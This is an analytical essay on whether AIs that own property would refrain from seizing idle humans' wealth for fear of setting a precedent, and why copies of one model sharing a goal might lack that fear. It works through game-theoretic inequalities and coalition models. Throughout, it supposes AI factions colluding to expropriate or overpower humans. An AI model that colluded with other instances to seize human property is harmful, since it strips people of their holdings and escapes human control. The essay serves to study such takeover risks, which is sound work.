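# Would copies of one AI model need to respect human property? Shared identity and the argument from precedent

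## Why AIs might spare human property to protect their own

Some people who write about the long-run future of artificial intelligence think that AIs able to take human wealth by force would leave it alone out of self-interest. Their precedent argument is that if AIs own property too, seizing what humans own would show everyone, including AIs, that a strong enough group can strip a weaker one of its property, and each AI would have to consider that it might be in the weaker group next time. An agent shows precedent-based restraint when it refrains from expropriation, which means taking someone's property without consent or fair payment, because the act would make its own property less safe later.

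An agent whose plans depend on keeping what it owns has a reason to avoid anything that makes ownership less secure. This reason does not depend on kindness or on any other feeling. Saying that the agent "fears" a precedent means only that it expects the precedent to lead to a loss.

The argument is about a future, around 2100, in which AIs do basically all the work. Daniel Filan sketched this future, and Guive Assadi, who has defended the argument at length, accepted the sketch in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 episode of Filan's AI safety research podcast, AXRP. For a few decades before then, AIs were better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so the two worked side by side under one system of property law, which stayed in place after human labour stopped mattering. Humans still own land and shares in companies, and they live on the proceeds. They do not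 own the AIs, which earn wages and can refuse tasks, sign contracts and hold stocks or bonds as a person can. Assadi would give these rights only to systems whose desires stay fairly constant across contexts, which for him excludes the chatbots of early 2026.

The humans in this picture are rich, idle and weak, and the AIs could overpower them.

### Short people and tall people

The economist Robin Hanson made a version of this argument in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), which imagines a society full of "uploads", software minds made by scanning human brains, that could multiply quickly and push wages down. To consider whether uploads would also take everything else by force, Hanson used the example of short people revolting against the tall. Many subgroups in any society could take over by force if they coordinated, but hardly any try. One reason is that if short people killed the tall tonight,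 the blond might be killed next week, and nobody could know where the killing would end. Another is that short people have tall friends. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations or segregated classes, so Hanson advised letting uploads live among ordinary people and trade through the same institutions. A footnote extends the advice to AIs capable of wanting to revolt.

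Hanson returned to the subject in 2009 in *Prefer Law to Values*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Two dozen experts at a workshop had mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values, and Hanson thought they had missed the larger point. Someone choosing a country to retire to cares more about low prices and safety from robbery than about what its inhabitants believe. Humans living among vastly more capable robots would be in a similar position, with little to sell and a great deal to lose. Hanson wrote that they could expect a comfortable old age if the robots kept the peace with them under the same law that the robots used among themselves.

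Hanson's commenters asked why the robots would keep obeying that law, and he replied the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*. He argued that a majority that wants to plunder a small group must first organise, which is hard, so the victims must own enough to make the effort worthwhile. Once the majority has organised, its members can more easily plunder another group. Each member is therefore more likely to become a victim in a later round, and that risk counts against taking part in the first. Hanson's example was that everyone else could agree to take retirees' property, but they don't.

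*Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong by a writer whom Hanson had partly persuaded, examines the mechanism more carefully. It describes law as a standing commitment by nearly everyone to side with the victim whenever one group tries to dominate another. A plotter who wants to exempt some minority from this protection faces two obstacles, neither of which depends on human psychology. First, the plotter has to recruit a majority without any recruit reporting the plot, and each new conspirator makes discovery more likely. Second, if the plot succeeds, the winners belong to a smaller society with a record of pillaging minorities. Everyone then thinks others are more likely to join another raid, which makes the next one easier to start.

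The essay also has a warning about evidence. That society spares the elderly and the left-handed tells us little about the power of law, because most people would feel bad about robbing them. Sympathy and fear of precedent predict the same behaviour in nearly every human case, and an AI may come with only one of the two. (The essay's other worry, that a sharp enough boundary around the victims could make the looting pass for a special case, matters a good deal to the dispute over copies.)

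The argument appeals to people worried about AI alignment because it does not require AIs to share human values. An AI is usually called aligned if it tries to do what its operator wants, and it might do so because it shares the operator's values or because it gets something in return. Employers routinely rely on the second reason. An AI that cared only about making paperclips, the field's stock example of an alien goal, could take a job and spend its wages on paperclips. It might prefer to own the whole world and turn it into paperclips, but a coup can fail, and war destroys much of what the winner hoped to get. Any agent with long-term plans also benefits from a predictable legal order, which robbing humans would damage. On this view, humans could survive among AIs with quite different goals, as long as the AIs had more to gain inside the legal order than outside it. An AI that expects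 newer models to overtake it has a further reason to protect property rights, since it will one day be a weak owner itself.

### Alaska and War Communism

Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, turned the argument into a policy proposal. In *The case for AI property rights*, last edited in January 2026, he argues that governments should let AIs own property so that they have something to lose. His main illustration is Alaska, whose wealth he estimates at about a trillion dollars, excluding federal property. The other forty-nine states could seize it, since they have enough votes to amend the Constitution and strip Alaskans of every right, and they would win any civil war that followed. Assadi grants that Americans care about Alaskans to some extent, but he thinks the bigger reason for restraint is that total expropriation would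 wreck trust in property everywhere.

Seizing human property would harm the remaining owners in two ways. Each would worry about being next. Even an owner who felt safe would find less to buy, because other people would stop working and investing once they doubted that they could keep the results. This second loss gives an AI a reason for restraint even if it is too powerful for anyone to rob, provided that it still depends on the work of others who could be robbed.

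The Alaska example shows that a majority can have both the power and the legal means to rob a minority and still refrain, but several explanations fit, and only one of them carries over to a society of AIs. Filan raised two doubts about the example in the AXRP interview. Alaskans would fight back, and they are in much the same position as other Americans. A Texan can easily imagine changing places with an Alaskan, whereas a highly intelligent AI may see no likeness between itself and an idle human. The LessWrong essay's point about sympathy raises a third doubt, which Assadi's concession about caring for Alaskans does not answer. Alaskans also do useful work, such as drilling oil and catching fish.

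Assadi has some independent support for his preferred explanation. If respect for property were an instinct, we would expect hunter-gatherers to show it. But according to the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, whom Assadi cites, a good hunter must hand over his kill, and a band may ridicule, shun or eventually murder one who persistently refuses. Large modern societies tolerate far more private wealth than any such band. So secure property looks like something people arrive at because it solves a coordination problem, and other kinds of agent might arrive at it too. That seems right, but it doesn't settle who would be included in the arrangement.

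Assadi answered the point about the likeness between Texans and Alaskans by saying that AIs would come in many grades. Once humans had lost everything, the weakest AIs would notice that they were now at the bottom. Filan objected that the weakest AIs would still do useful work, so the others could take property only from those who produce nothing. Assadi replied that the weakest AIs would also stop being useful at some point, while still holding their savings. Even if the best AIs were sure of never becoming victims, they might still face something like a general strike from the lower grades, or at least a demand for higher pay.

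His second example is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921. The Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned food from peasants, outlawed private trade and took steps towards abolishing money. Lenin expected the result to be the greatest state in the world within half a year. In the interview, Assadi said that industrial output instead fell by 80 per cent, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, while Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 per cent of their people. He called it perhaps the greatest economic catastrophe in Russian history.

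Economic historians confirm that the collapse was the worst of Russia's twentieth century. Harrison and Markevich (2010), in *Russia's Real National Income*, used original sources to fill the gap in the country's national accounts between 1913 and 1928. They found that the economy held up somewhat better in the First World War than earlier scholars believed, and did correspondingly worse under War Communism. They also confirmed that the losses persisted. Their series covers national income as a whole, so it cannot be used to check each of Assadi's separate figures, such as those on wages or city populations. But it gives no reason to think that he exaggerates the disaster, and it shows that some of the damage earlier scholars attributed to the war years happened in the period he blames.

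The cause is harder to identify. When the same two historians published a fuller version, *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (Markevich and Harrison 2011), they described the worse-than-expected performance as that of the Civil War. Both labels are fair, because the confiscations and the fighting happened in the same years and the fall in national income reflects both. According to 1914-1918-online's *Post-war Economies (Russian Empire)*, the economy was already in crisis by October 1917, with labour productivity collapsing and the cities short of food and fuel. Assadi's post mentions the devastation of both wars, but he gave the figures in the interview without that qualification, and a listener could easily attribute the whole 80 per cent to the abolition of property.

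The example has a further problem, even if expropriation caused the entire fall in output. The Bolsheviks took grain from the peasants who grew it. Peasants who expect to lose their surplus have little reason to sow one, so output drops at once. Humans in Assadi's future produce nothing, so taking their land and shares would not directly reduce output. Any damage would have to come from what the AIs concluded about their own safety. War Communism is good evidence that producers who feel insecure produce less, but much weaker evidence that taking property from people who produce nothing makes producers feel insecure.

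### Why this is not an argument from trade

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also want AIs to have property rights for the sake of human safety, and their argument is easily confused with Assadi's. Their paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to mutual conflict. Humans have reason to switch off or retrain an AI with the wrong goals, and the AI has reason to prevent that. A treaty between them would be worthless because, after a breach, there might be nobody left to enforce it.

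Salib and Goldstein propose ordinary commerce as the way out of conflict. In their example, a buyer and a seller have no court to appeal to. If both perform their contract, each gets a payoff of 3, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one performs, that party gets 0 and the cheat gets 5, so both cheat and each ends up with 1. When a court enforces the contract, a lone cheat's payoff drops to 2 and the partner's rises to 2, which makes performing the better choice whatever the other party does. Such contracts are small enough for courts to handle and leave both sides better off. Over years, millions of them add up to far more than either side could grab in a single attack, so AIs would keep the peace in order to keep trading.

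That requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein say so openly, and they think that humans will have it for longer than most people expect: even when AIs are better at every valuable task, an AI's time may be worth so much that it pays to leave the lesser jobs to people. Assadi makes no such assumption. His humans can be pure rentiers, people who live entirely on what they own, whom no AI would ever want to hire. Expropriating them would still weaken property rights in general, he argues, and the AIs hold property. (He claims another advantage, that AIs with a right to their wages would give companies a commercial reason to solve alignment, because only an AI that wanted to repay its training costs would do so.)

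The precedent argument therefore has to work exactly where the argument from trade fails, and Salib and Goldstein's discussion of a different proposal shows how hard that is. They doubt that humans could protect themselves by promising AIs only a right not to be harmed. Keeping such a promise would burden humans and bring them nothing in return, so AIs would have good reason not to believe it. A human rentier's claim on an AI economy has the same problem with the parties reversed, because the AIs would give up land and capital and receive nothing from humans in exchange. If AIs respect the claim, it must be because of what they owe or fear from each other.

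### The place of copies

Assadi calls what holds the AIs together a focal point, which is a solution that parties settle on because each expects the others to. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station, with no phones, may both go to the big clock only because each thinks the other will. "Everyone keeps what they own" works the same way, and as Assadi says, it protects humans only if the AIs would lose more than they gained by moving to another focal point.

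He considers three other ways property could exclude humans. First, it could all belong to a single superintelligence, which would have nobody to coordinate with and no reason for restraint. He accepts that the argument fails in this case. He puts the chance of the runaway software progress that might produce such a system at 5 to 10 per cent, a personal guess based on his expectation that chips and fresh data would run short. Second, property could belong only to agents with superhuman powers of coordination. He answers that even perfectly rational parties fail to reach agreement when they hold private information or cannot bind their future selves, and that AIs will not escape these difficulties altogether. Third, property could belong only to AIs, simply because they are AIs. He replies that most boundaries between groups never lead to war, that future coalitions may well mix humans and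 machines, and that granting AIs rights removes the grievance most likely to unite them.

The list omits a fourth candidate, in which only one model and its relatives have property. Assadi reasonably asks why anyone should think that "disparate" AIs would act like a single agent, but many of the AIs in question might not be disparate.

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are set by training. A company can load the same weights onto thousands of machines at once. Each running instance is a copy, with the same weights as the others but its own task and its own context, which is the text and other information it has been given. Developers can also train an existing model further, on legal work for example, to produce a fine-tune, whose weights differ somewhat from the original's. A successor is a later, more capable model that replaces an earlier one, whether or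 not developers built it from the earlier one.

Filan pointed out to Assadi that copying makes AIs different from the Americans in the Alaska example. Americans who conquered Alaska could not fill it with copies of themselves, but strong AIs that destroyed weaker ones could run more copies of themselves on the captured machines. Assadi accepted this difference but replied that computers are easier to wreck than land, so weak AIs facing expropriation might blow up their own data centre and leave nothing to steal.

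Whether the copies would be at peace with each other is a separate question, which Hanson left open in 1994. He wrote that some families of uploads made from one mind might be very loyal and others might fight constantly. The answer depends largely on what "the same values" means. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson on LessWrong, distinguishes two senses. People can share a taste, as when you and I each want pleasure for ourselves, or they can want the same thing to happen. Two agents who share only a taste for wealth compete for it, while two who want the same forest planted have no reason to fight over who plants it.

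The objection to the precedent argument assumes that the AIs able to seize human property are mostly copies and fine-tunes of one model, that they want the same outcome regardless of which of them brings it about, and that they can trust one another not to turn on their own kind. If so, none of them has reason to fear that taking human property would set a precedent for taking its own. Human property would then be safe only as long as someone outside that group was both strong enough and worried enough to defend it.

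## How fear of a precedent restrains the strong, and why one faction would lack it

An agent that could take someone's property has to weigh what it would gain against what the taking would cost. A purely self-interested agent takes the property only if:

V > C + q × W + L

V is the value of what the agent takes, and C is the cost of the fight. W is the wealth the agent already owns, and q is how much the taking raises the chance that it later loses that wealth. L is what it loses when frightened outsiders work and invest less. A precedent can restrain the agent only through q and L, so if both are zero, its decision depends only on V and C.

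By definition, q counts only the risk that the taking adds. Suppose an AI expects stronger AIs to rob it in thirty years whatever it does now. It has much to lose, but its q is zero, because sparing humans today would not make it safer. For q to be above zero, seeing the humans robbed must change what other agents expect or are willing to do. Guive Assadi accepts a condition of this kind. He writes that property rights will go on constraining AIs if AIs still have to predict each other's future behaviour from past behaviour. An AI with a better way of predicting the others, such as knowing that they run on the same weights, would learn less from what happened to the humans.

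C includes anything police, courts or other AIs do to stop the taker, and also the victims' own resistance. Assadi pointed out in the AXRP interview that insurgents often do serious damage to much stronger opponents, so even economically useless humans might blow up some things AIs want. Filan added that the more valuable those things are, the more a weak opponent can destroy, unless security also improves. Neither wanted the case to depend on this.

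V can also be larger than the market value of the property. Filan thought early AIs would want to kill people mainly because people might switch them off or build rival AIs with different goals. Removing that threat would be part of the gain. Assadi replied that property rights would change that calculation, presumably because an AI with legal standing has less to fear from people.

### The same wealth in different hands

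The following illustrations use invented numbers to show how much depends on who the owners are. In each, total wealth is 100 and humans own 10.

Suppose that nine rival AIs own 10 each and would split the humans' 10 equally. Each would gain about 1.1. If the fight cost nothing and nobody worked any less afterwards, an AI would have only the precedent to worry about, and any q above 11 per cent would deter it. (If a later robber would take the spoils as well as the original 10, the figure falls to 10 per cent.)

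The number of rivals does not affect this result. With ninety AIs owning 1 each, the gain and the stake both shrink to a tenth, so the threshold stays the same. The threshold depends on the ratio of human wealth to AI wealth, so fear of a precedent protects humans better as their share falls. If humans owned 1 and the AIs owned 99, a q of just over 1 per cent would be enough to deter an AI from joining in. If each side owned 50, joining in would double an AI's wealth, and deterring it would take a q of at least 50 per cent, even if a later robber would take everything it had. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most of the world's property, because they will command higher wages than people and invest what they earn. His argument is weakest in the years before that happens, although humans would presumably be better able to defend themselves in those years, which would make C larger.

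The threshold is low among the nine rivals because they have to share the 10. If one of them could take all of it, it would double its wealth, and a small risk of later loss would not deter it. Only C could, and C would be high if the other eight enforced the law against the thief. So a society of rival AIs would need ordinary law enforcement against single thieves, while the fear of precedent would restrain groups large enough to overpower the police.

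Suppose the same 90 belongs instead to copies of one model that have a common goal, meaning a goal about the state of the world that is equally satisfied whichever copy brings it about. A copy that loses its land to another copy loses nothing it cares about. The copies are a faction, which is a set of agents that act together and do not take from one another. They own everything that humans don't, so nobody is left to rob them later and q is zero. L is also zero, because the only outsiders are humans, who produce nothing anyway. The faction will take the humans' 10 unless it would lose at least that much in the fight.

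The AIs in these two illustrations could be the same machines running the same weights, so identical weights alone do not turn case one into case two. Nine copies of one model would still be rivals if each had an own-account goal, which is a goal that refers to its holder, such as "that I own more".

A loss of 10 is not absurdly high. Humans could cancel the faction's whole gain if they were able to destroy a ninth of its holdings, or less if the fighting also ruined some of the disputed property. But this is ordinary deterrence, which lasts only as long as humans can do that much damage. The precedent argument interested people because it was supposed to work even after humans lost that ability.

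A mixed economy is more realistic than either extreme. Suppose one faction owns 60, other AIs own 30 and humans own 10. Taking the humans' 10 would cost the faction 1, and it would lose another 5 because the other AIs would work and invest less. If q is the chance that the precedent leads to the faction being robbed of its own 60, the taking pays only if 10 exceeds 1 + 60q + 5, so any q above 6.7 per cent deters the faction. Without the loss of 5, q would have to exceed 15 per cent. If the faction were sure that nobody could ever rob it, the loss of 5 would not deter it, because it would still come out 4 ahead.

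It is hard to see why q would be as high as 6.7 per cent in this economy. After the taking, the faction would own 70 of the 100, and the other AIs could not easily take its property as it had taken the humans'. For that to happen, either the balance of power would have to shift later, perhaps because somebody built a much stronger model, or the faction would have to break up.

The faction might also bribe the other AIs. If it gave them a third of the spoils, to match their third of AI wealth, it would keep about 6.7. If that reassured them enough to bring L to zero, the faction would do better than by keeping everything and frightening them, and only a q above 9.4 per cent would deter it. The bribe might reassure the other AIs or only remind them of what had just happened to the last weak owners, depending on where they think the taking would stop.

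### How distrust protects a weak party

The calculations above take q, the danger of being next, as a given. One explanation for that danger comes from a model of power struggles inside a ruling group. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008), in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, asked when members of such a group would turn on each other if no law or constitution held them back. Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, restate the argument and change one of its assumptions.

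In the original model, each member has a fixed amount of power. Any group with more power than everyone outside it always succeeds if it tries to remove the outsiders. Members think ahead, but they cannot make binding promises about what they will do after a removal.

Suppose three parties have powers of 3, 4 and 5, so any two can remove the third. Party 5 proposes to party 4 that they remove party 3. If members share the benefits of ruling in proportion to their power, the offer looks attractive to 4, whose share would rise from a third to four-ninths. But once 3 has gone, nothing stops 5 from removing 4. Party 4 foresees this and refuses. Party 3 refuses to join either 4 or 5 for the same reason. In every pair, the weaker partner would be the next victim, so no pair forms and all three survive.

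Party 3 is safe although it is the weakest and nobody likes it. It is safe because 4 does not trust 5.

If 4 and 5 are instead one faction, with the same powers as before, 4 could lose its reason for refusing in two ways. Party 4 might be confident that 5 would never attack it. Or the two might share a goal, in which case 4 would not mind an attack, because 5 would use whatever it took for the same purpose. Either way, 4 agrees, and a faction with a power of 9 removes a party with a power of 3. Party 3 has lost its protection even though no party's power has changed.

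With only three parties, any alliance of two is stronger than the one left out. In a larger group, the size of the faction matters. Polborn and Polborn give the example of a junta whose four members have powers of 20, 11, 7 and 3, which is stable under the original rules. Nobody will help the strongest member remove one of the others, because the strongest would then be more powerful than the remaining two together. The three weaker members won't combine against the strongest either, because the member with 11 could then remove the other two.

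If the 11 and the 7 form a faction with a power of 18, the weakest member, the 3, is still safe. The faction cannot beat the 20 and the 3 together, and it will not help the 20 remove the 3, because the 20 could then beat the faction. But if the 20 and the 11 joined up, they would have 31 of the 41 and could remove the others. So two powerful members can merge without endangering the weakest one, as long as their faction does not outweigh everybody else combined. The objection about copies therefore holds only if the copies' faction is that powerful, or if the rest would not bother to resist it.

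### Where the model falls short of the precedent argument

The restraint in the three-party example would protect humans living among rival AIs only if humans had enough power to affect the balance. If a fourth party with a power of one half joins the original three, whose powers are 3, 4 and 5, those three can remove it together and return to their stable arrangement, in which none of them dares to attack another. None of the three has to fear being removed next, so nothing discourages them from joining the attack.

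Polborn and Polborn explain that because players in the original model look ahead, a group in an unstable arrangement moves to a stable one in a single step. Anyone due for removal in a second step would refuse to take part in the first, so the purges stop at a predictable point. Idle humans in a world run by AIs would be much more like the party with one half than the party with 3.

The precedent argument therefore works only if robbing the humans makes the AIs less safe from each other by changing what everyone expects to happen next. The model does not include this effect, and distrust among the AIs is not enough to produce it. The effect is possible in reality, because real owners are much less certain than the players in the model about who could beat whom and where a purge would end. But it has to be argued for, and Filan's suspicion that AIs could take from the useless and stop there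 seems more plausible in light of the model.

The assumption that Polborn and Polborn change is that the stronger side always wins. In their version, an attacking side with power a beats a defending side with power d with probability

a^α / (a^α + d^α)

where α is a number that measures how reliably strength decides a fight. With a very large α, the stronger side almost always wins, as in the original model. They concentrate on values above 1.

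With powers of 3, 4 and 5 and α at 2, this formula gives parties 4 and 5 a 90 per cent chance of beating 3. Party 5 will then turn on 4, as before, but 4 has a 39 per cent chance of winning that second fight. Its overall chance of ending up with everything is about 35 per cent, which is slightly better than the third of the benefits that it gets in peace. The uncertainty therefore leads it to join the attack, even though it knows that 5 will betray it. With α at 3, its chance falls to just under 33 per cent and it declines.

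These margins are small, but Polborn and Polborn find that for most values of α, no division of power among three parties is stable. Stability requires large differences in power between all three and an intermediate level of uncertainty. A party may also start a fight alone, knowing that another will feel forced to join. The paper's main example is the Soviet leadership after Lenin's death. Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky helped Stalin to expel Kamenev and Zinoviev, and lost their own places in the Politburo a few years later.

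Mutual distrust therefore protects the weak less than the original example suggests, which would be a problem for humans even if every AI were a rival of every other. An AI can understand that it might be attacked next and still decide that the gamble is worth taking. Distrust still offers some protection, but a faction removes it. With α at 2, a faction made of 4 and 5 would hold three-quarters of the benefits in peace. If it attacked 3, it would have a 90 per cent chance of getting all of them and would not face a second fight afterwards.

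An alliance could also form without trust or shared goals. Polborn and Polborn mention Fan's (2019) extension of the original model, in which agents can destroy some of their own power to make an alliance credible. If agent 5 gave up one unit of power, it and agent 4 would be evenly matched, so neither could be sure of removing the other. Together they would still be more than twice as strong as agent 3. Copies with equal resources start out evenly matched, so even copies that cared only about their own wealth might be safer allies for each other than two random AIs, at least until one copy got ahead.

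### The exception that Assadi allows

Assadi makes an exception for AIs without coordination problems, as he does for the lone superintelligence. He argues that property rights exist to solve coordination problems, so AIs that had none would have no reason to keep those rights.

In the AXRP interview, Assadi estimated a roughly 5 to 10 per cent risk of something like human extinction or enslavement even if governments followed his advice. He worried mostly about a single AI that quickly became far more capable than everyone else, then widened this to include "a well-coordinated society of AIs" that rapidly outgrew the rest of the world economy and no longer depended on it. In the inequality, L would be zero for such a society because it would need nothing from outsiders, and q would be zero because no outsider could threaten it and no member would want to.

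A faction of copies is an obvious candidate for that description. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes it true by definition. A footnote treats any amount of machinery as one AI if it does not seriously compete with itself as it grows. Instances all working toward the same end are "pieces of the same AI", though the footnote describes this wording as more semantic than substantive.

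If we count agents this way, copies with a common goal are a single agent, and Assadi's concession covers them. The two sides would then agree in principle on this point, but they would still disagree about whether real copies would behave as a single agent, and a definition cannot settle that.

The main text of the same page makes a broader claim, which applies even if no AIs are copies. Two AIs could agree to respect each other's property without agreeing that humans own most of the Earth. Nor would either AI have to treat the other as a thief for robbing humans, any more than people think a farmer is a thief for taking eggs from his hens. If Anyone Builds It challenges q directly, by denying that other AIs would see the act as a precedent for anything that concerned them. This is a stronger claim than the objection about copies, which is only that copies wouldn't be frightened, though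 rival AIs might well be.

A faction of copies would also differ from the AIs with superhuman powers of coordination that Assadi considered. The copies might have no special talent for reaching agreement with strangers, but they would only have to agree with one another.

Assadi gives a low probability to runaway software progress, the most likely route to a lone superintelligence. He bases his estimate on a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which the crucial quantity, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. When AIs improve their own software, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below 1. From historical data that he considers very noisy, Assadi puts the odds that r is above 1 at about even, then lowers them to allow for shortages of chips and data.

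A faction of copies could form without any of this, even if progress were slow throughout. If one developer's model were better or cheaper than the others for most kinds of work, businesses would have reason to use it for that work, and after some years its copies might be earning most of the wages that AIs earn. In the AXRP interview, Filan raised the similar possibility of one AI becoming much smarter than humans very slowly while, for some reason, no other AIs existed. Assadi thought such an AI would be more dangerous than a varied population of AIs but less dangerous than a single AI that took off quickly.

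Assadi has some reason to expect variety among AIs. He said it would be wasteful to build a gigantic brain for simple, repetitive jobs, so the best possible economy might always include small models alongside large ones. But one developer can make both, and the small ones might well be trained to have the same goals as the large ones. Assadi also allowed that AIs might develop nationalist ideologies, and he agreed when Filan suggested that Claude, Anthropic's model, might have a nationalism of its own. He expects many states with different mixtures of humans and AIs, and some wars and expropriation among them, but he regards that as quite different from AIs uniting against humanity.

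### The four premises

The claim that copies would have no fear of a precedent rests on four premises.

1. Copies of one model want the same things. They must have a common goal, so that none of them minds which copy ends up holding the property. "Whether copies of one model want the same things" tests this premise.
2. Copies can predict and trust one another. Each must be able to count on the others to join in taking human property and not to turn on it afterwards. "Whether copies can predict and trust one another" deals with the theory, and "How copies behave together in experiments and incidents" looks at how existing models act, which bears on the first premise too.
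3. No successor threatens them. If one does, the copies may some day be the weak owners themselves. "Whether a model would fear its successors" takes up this possibility.
4. Outsiders are too weak or too unconcerned to matter. Other AIs might fight, go on strike or raise their prices if they thought that they were next. "Whether other AIs would object, and where they would draw the line" examines how likely that is.

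People with no stake in this dispute often take the first premise for granted. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too*, which discusses whether the law should treat AIs as persons, says that a company could duplicate an AI overnight into thousands or millions of near-identical versions, "each sharing essentially the same interests". Software can be copied this way, but it is a further claim that the copies would share interests, and those interests might amount to no more than a shared desire for wealth.

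The first two premises can partly substitute for each other. If copies share a common goal, no copy has anything of its own to protect from the rest, and it needs to trust them only to act competently and at the right time. If each copy has its own goals instead, they are nine rivals again, and the objection depends on whether they can make agreements that hold after they have robbed the humans. Copies might manage that better than other AIs could. So evidence that copies compete with each other would not by itself refute the objection, but the objection would then depend much more on the second premise.

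The third and fourth premises are different because they don't follow from harmony among the copies. A perfectly united faction might still face a stronger successor or depend on the work of other AIs. It would then have something to lose, like the faction with 60, and how much it had to lose would matter.

For the same reason, one false premise would not be enough to make humans safe. Suppose the faction with 60 thinks a stronger successor has a 50 per cent chance of stripping it of everything, and that sparing humans now would reduce this to 47 per cent. The third premise is then false, since a successor does threaten the copies. But q is only 3 per cent, less than half of what it would take to deter them. Sparing the humans would be worthwhile only if it reduced the danger to about 43 per cent or less.

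Even if all four premises are true, the copies might not rob anyone. They would not fear setting a precedent, but they might still lose too much in a fight, or they might care about people. Assadi thinks AIs will probably be fond of humans, at least at first, but he leaves this out because he wants an argument that works without it.

Developers and governments may also be able to influence whether the premises hold. This is easiest to imagine for the first two, since somebody has to decide how to train a model and whether its copies share one bank account or have one each. "Proposals to give copies separate property and separate interests" covers attempts to make those two premises false.

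## Whether copies of one model want the same things

The first premise is that copies of one model have a common goal, which their identical weights might seem to guarantee. But they could instead all have the same own-account goal, which would make them rivals. (An AI "wants" something here if it reliably acts to bring it about. Nothing depends on whether it has feelings.)

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), gave a precise account of this difference. On the usual view, to want something is to want a proposition to be true, and Lewis took a proposition to be the set of possible worlds where it holds. He argued that some wants do not fit this view. Imagine two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest. Both like their world exactly as it is, and neither much cares which god he is. If one of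 them came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would have a new want, but he would not want the world to be different in any way.

Lewis concluded that to want something is to want to have some characteristic. Someone with a common goal, such as wanting more paperclips to exist, wants to live in a world with more paperclips, which is a characteristic that either everyone in a world has or no one does. Someone with an own-account goal, such as wanting to be rich, wants a characteristic that some people have and their neighbours lack. Lewis compared a crusader, who wants to live in a world without avoidable misery, to a snob, who wants to live in a better part of town. Crusaders can work together to get what they want, whereas two snobs may end up bidding for the same house.

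Another of Lewis's examples shows why copies with identical weights may not share a goal. Heimson is a madman who believes that he is David Hume. His head could match Hume's in every respect relevant to the belief, and Lewis argued that the two men would then believe the same thing, although Hume would be right and Heimson wrong. Similarly, if two copies with matching weights and contexts both want to be rich, they have the same want, but one may become rich while the other does not. Identical weights guarantee at most that copies in the same situation have the same want, not that they have a common goal.

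Training may not determine which kind of goal a model learns. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that an AI trained to be helpful might want the user to get help, or might want to be the one who helps. They call the second kind of goal indexical, meaning that the agent is satisfied only if it achieves the goal itself. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro, for example, is not satisfied when a friend climbs it. During training, both goals would usually produce the same behaviour, because the copy doing the task is the only one able to help. The developer would then reward both equally and might not know which one the model had learned. The difference would show only later, when a copy could help most by letting another copy take over.

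### When copies partly share a goal

Copies might also want a mixture of things, some for the world and some for themselves. In the earlier illustration, nine copies each own 10 and humans own another 10. Suppose each copy values a unit of wealth held by another copy as much as k units of its own. The copies are pure rivals if k is 0 and have a common goal if k is 1.

A copy that joins in robbing the humans gains 1.1 for itself, and the other eight copies gain 8.9 between them, so the robbery is worth 1.1 + 8.9k to it. If the precedent later costs it its own 10, and other copies end up with that wealth, it loses only 10 × (1 − k). Leaving aside the cost of the fight and any loss of work, the fear of precedent deters the copy only if

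q > (1.1 + 8.9k) / (10 × (1 − k))

where q is still the added risk of losing its wealth. With k at 0, the threshold is the 11 per cent that applied to the nine rivals. With k at 0.1, it doubles to 22 per cent, and with k at 0.25 it reaches 44 per cent. Once k is a little under a half, the threshold passes 100 per cent and no precedent could deter the copy at all.

The threshold rises so quickly because copies with a shared goal have more reason to commit the first robbery and less reason to fear the second. The objection therefore doesn't require copies to be perfectly selfless towards one another. Copies that cared half as much about each other's wealth as about their own would still be rivals in everyday business, but they would have no reason to fear this precedent.

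The result assumes that the later robber is another copy and that the robbery destroys nothing. If an outsider took the wealth instead, a k of 0.25 would raise the threshold only to 33 per cent, because the victim's loss would no longer be partly offset by a gain to other copies.

### Bank accounts, clients, owners and experience

Giving each copy its own bank account does not by itself make the copies rivals. Two branches of a charity may have separate budgets, and neither need object if the charity moves money to the branch that can do more good. Similarly, a copy that wanted money only to make paperclips would give its savings to another copy that could make more paperclips with them, while a copy that wanted a large balance for its own sake would refuse. If developers rewarded each copy for the size of its own balance, the copies could over time come to want large balances for themselves.

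Copies with a common goal can also disagree about how to reach it. A copy that has spent months planning a paperclip factory may think another copy's design wastes steel, and it would then mind losing its steel to that copy. In the terms used above, its k would be below 1 even though both want the same outcome. Such disagreements should be smaller among copies that can share what they know, and they give little reason to fear total ruin.

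Copies will sometimes negotiate against each other because both sides are using the same model. "That my client gets a good price" is an own-account goal, since it refers to its holder through the word "my", even though the copy gains nothing for itself. The rivalry could be shallow, like that between English barristers from the same chambers, who can appear on opposite sides of a case and go back to being colleagues afterwards. Copies might likewise serve their clients because they all want commerce to run smoothly, and we could then infer little from a hard-fought negotiation about whether they feared each other.

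If copies cared about their clients' success as an end in itself, the rivalry between them would be stronger. But a copy that worked for a human would then have a more direct reason to oppose expropriation, since its own client would be among the victims. This loyalty would protect humans, and the fear of precedent would add little.

The contest between the copies might also be less real than it looked. In *The Pando Problem* (2025), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the right hand fence against the left. He found it easy to stage a fake fight but hard to have a real one, because whatever controls each hand has too much information about the other. The comparison is limited because a person's hands share one brain, whereas two negotiating copies have separate contexts and cannot normally read each other's instructions.

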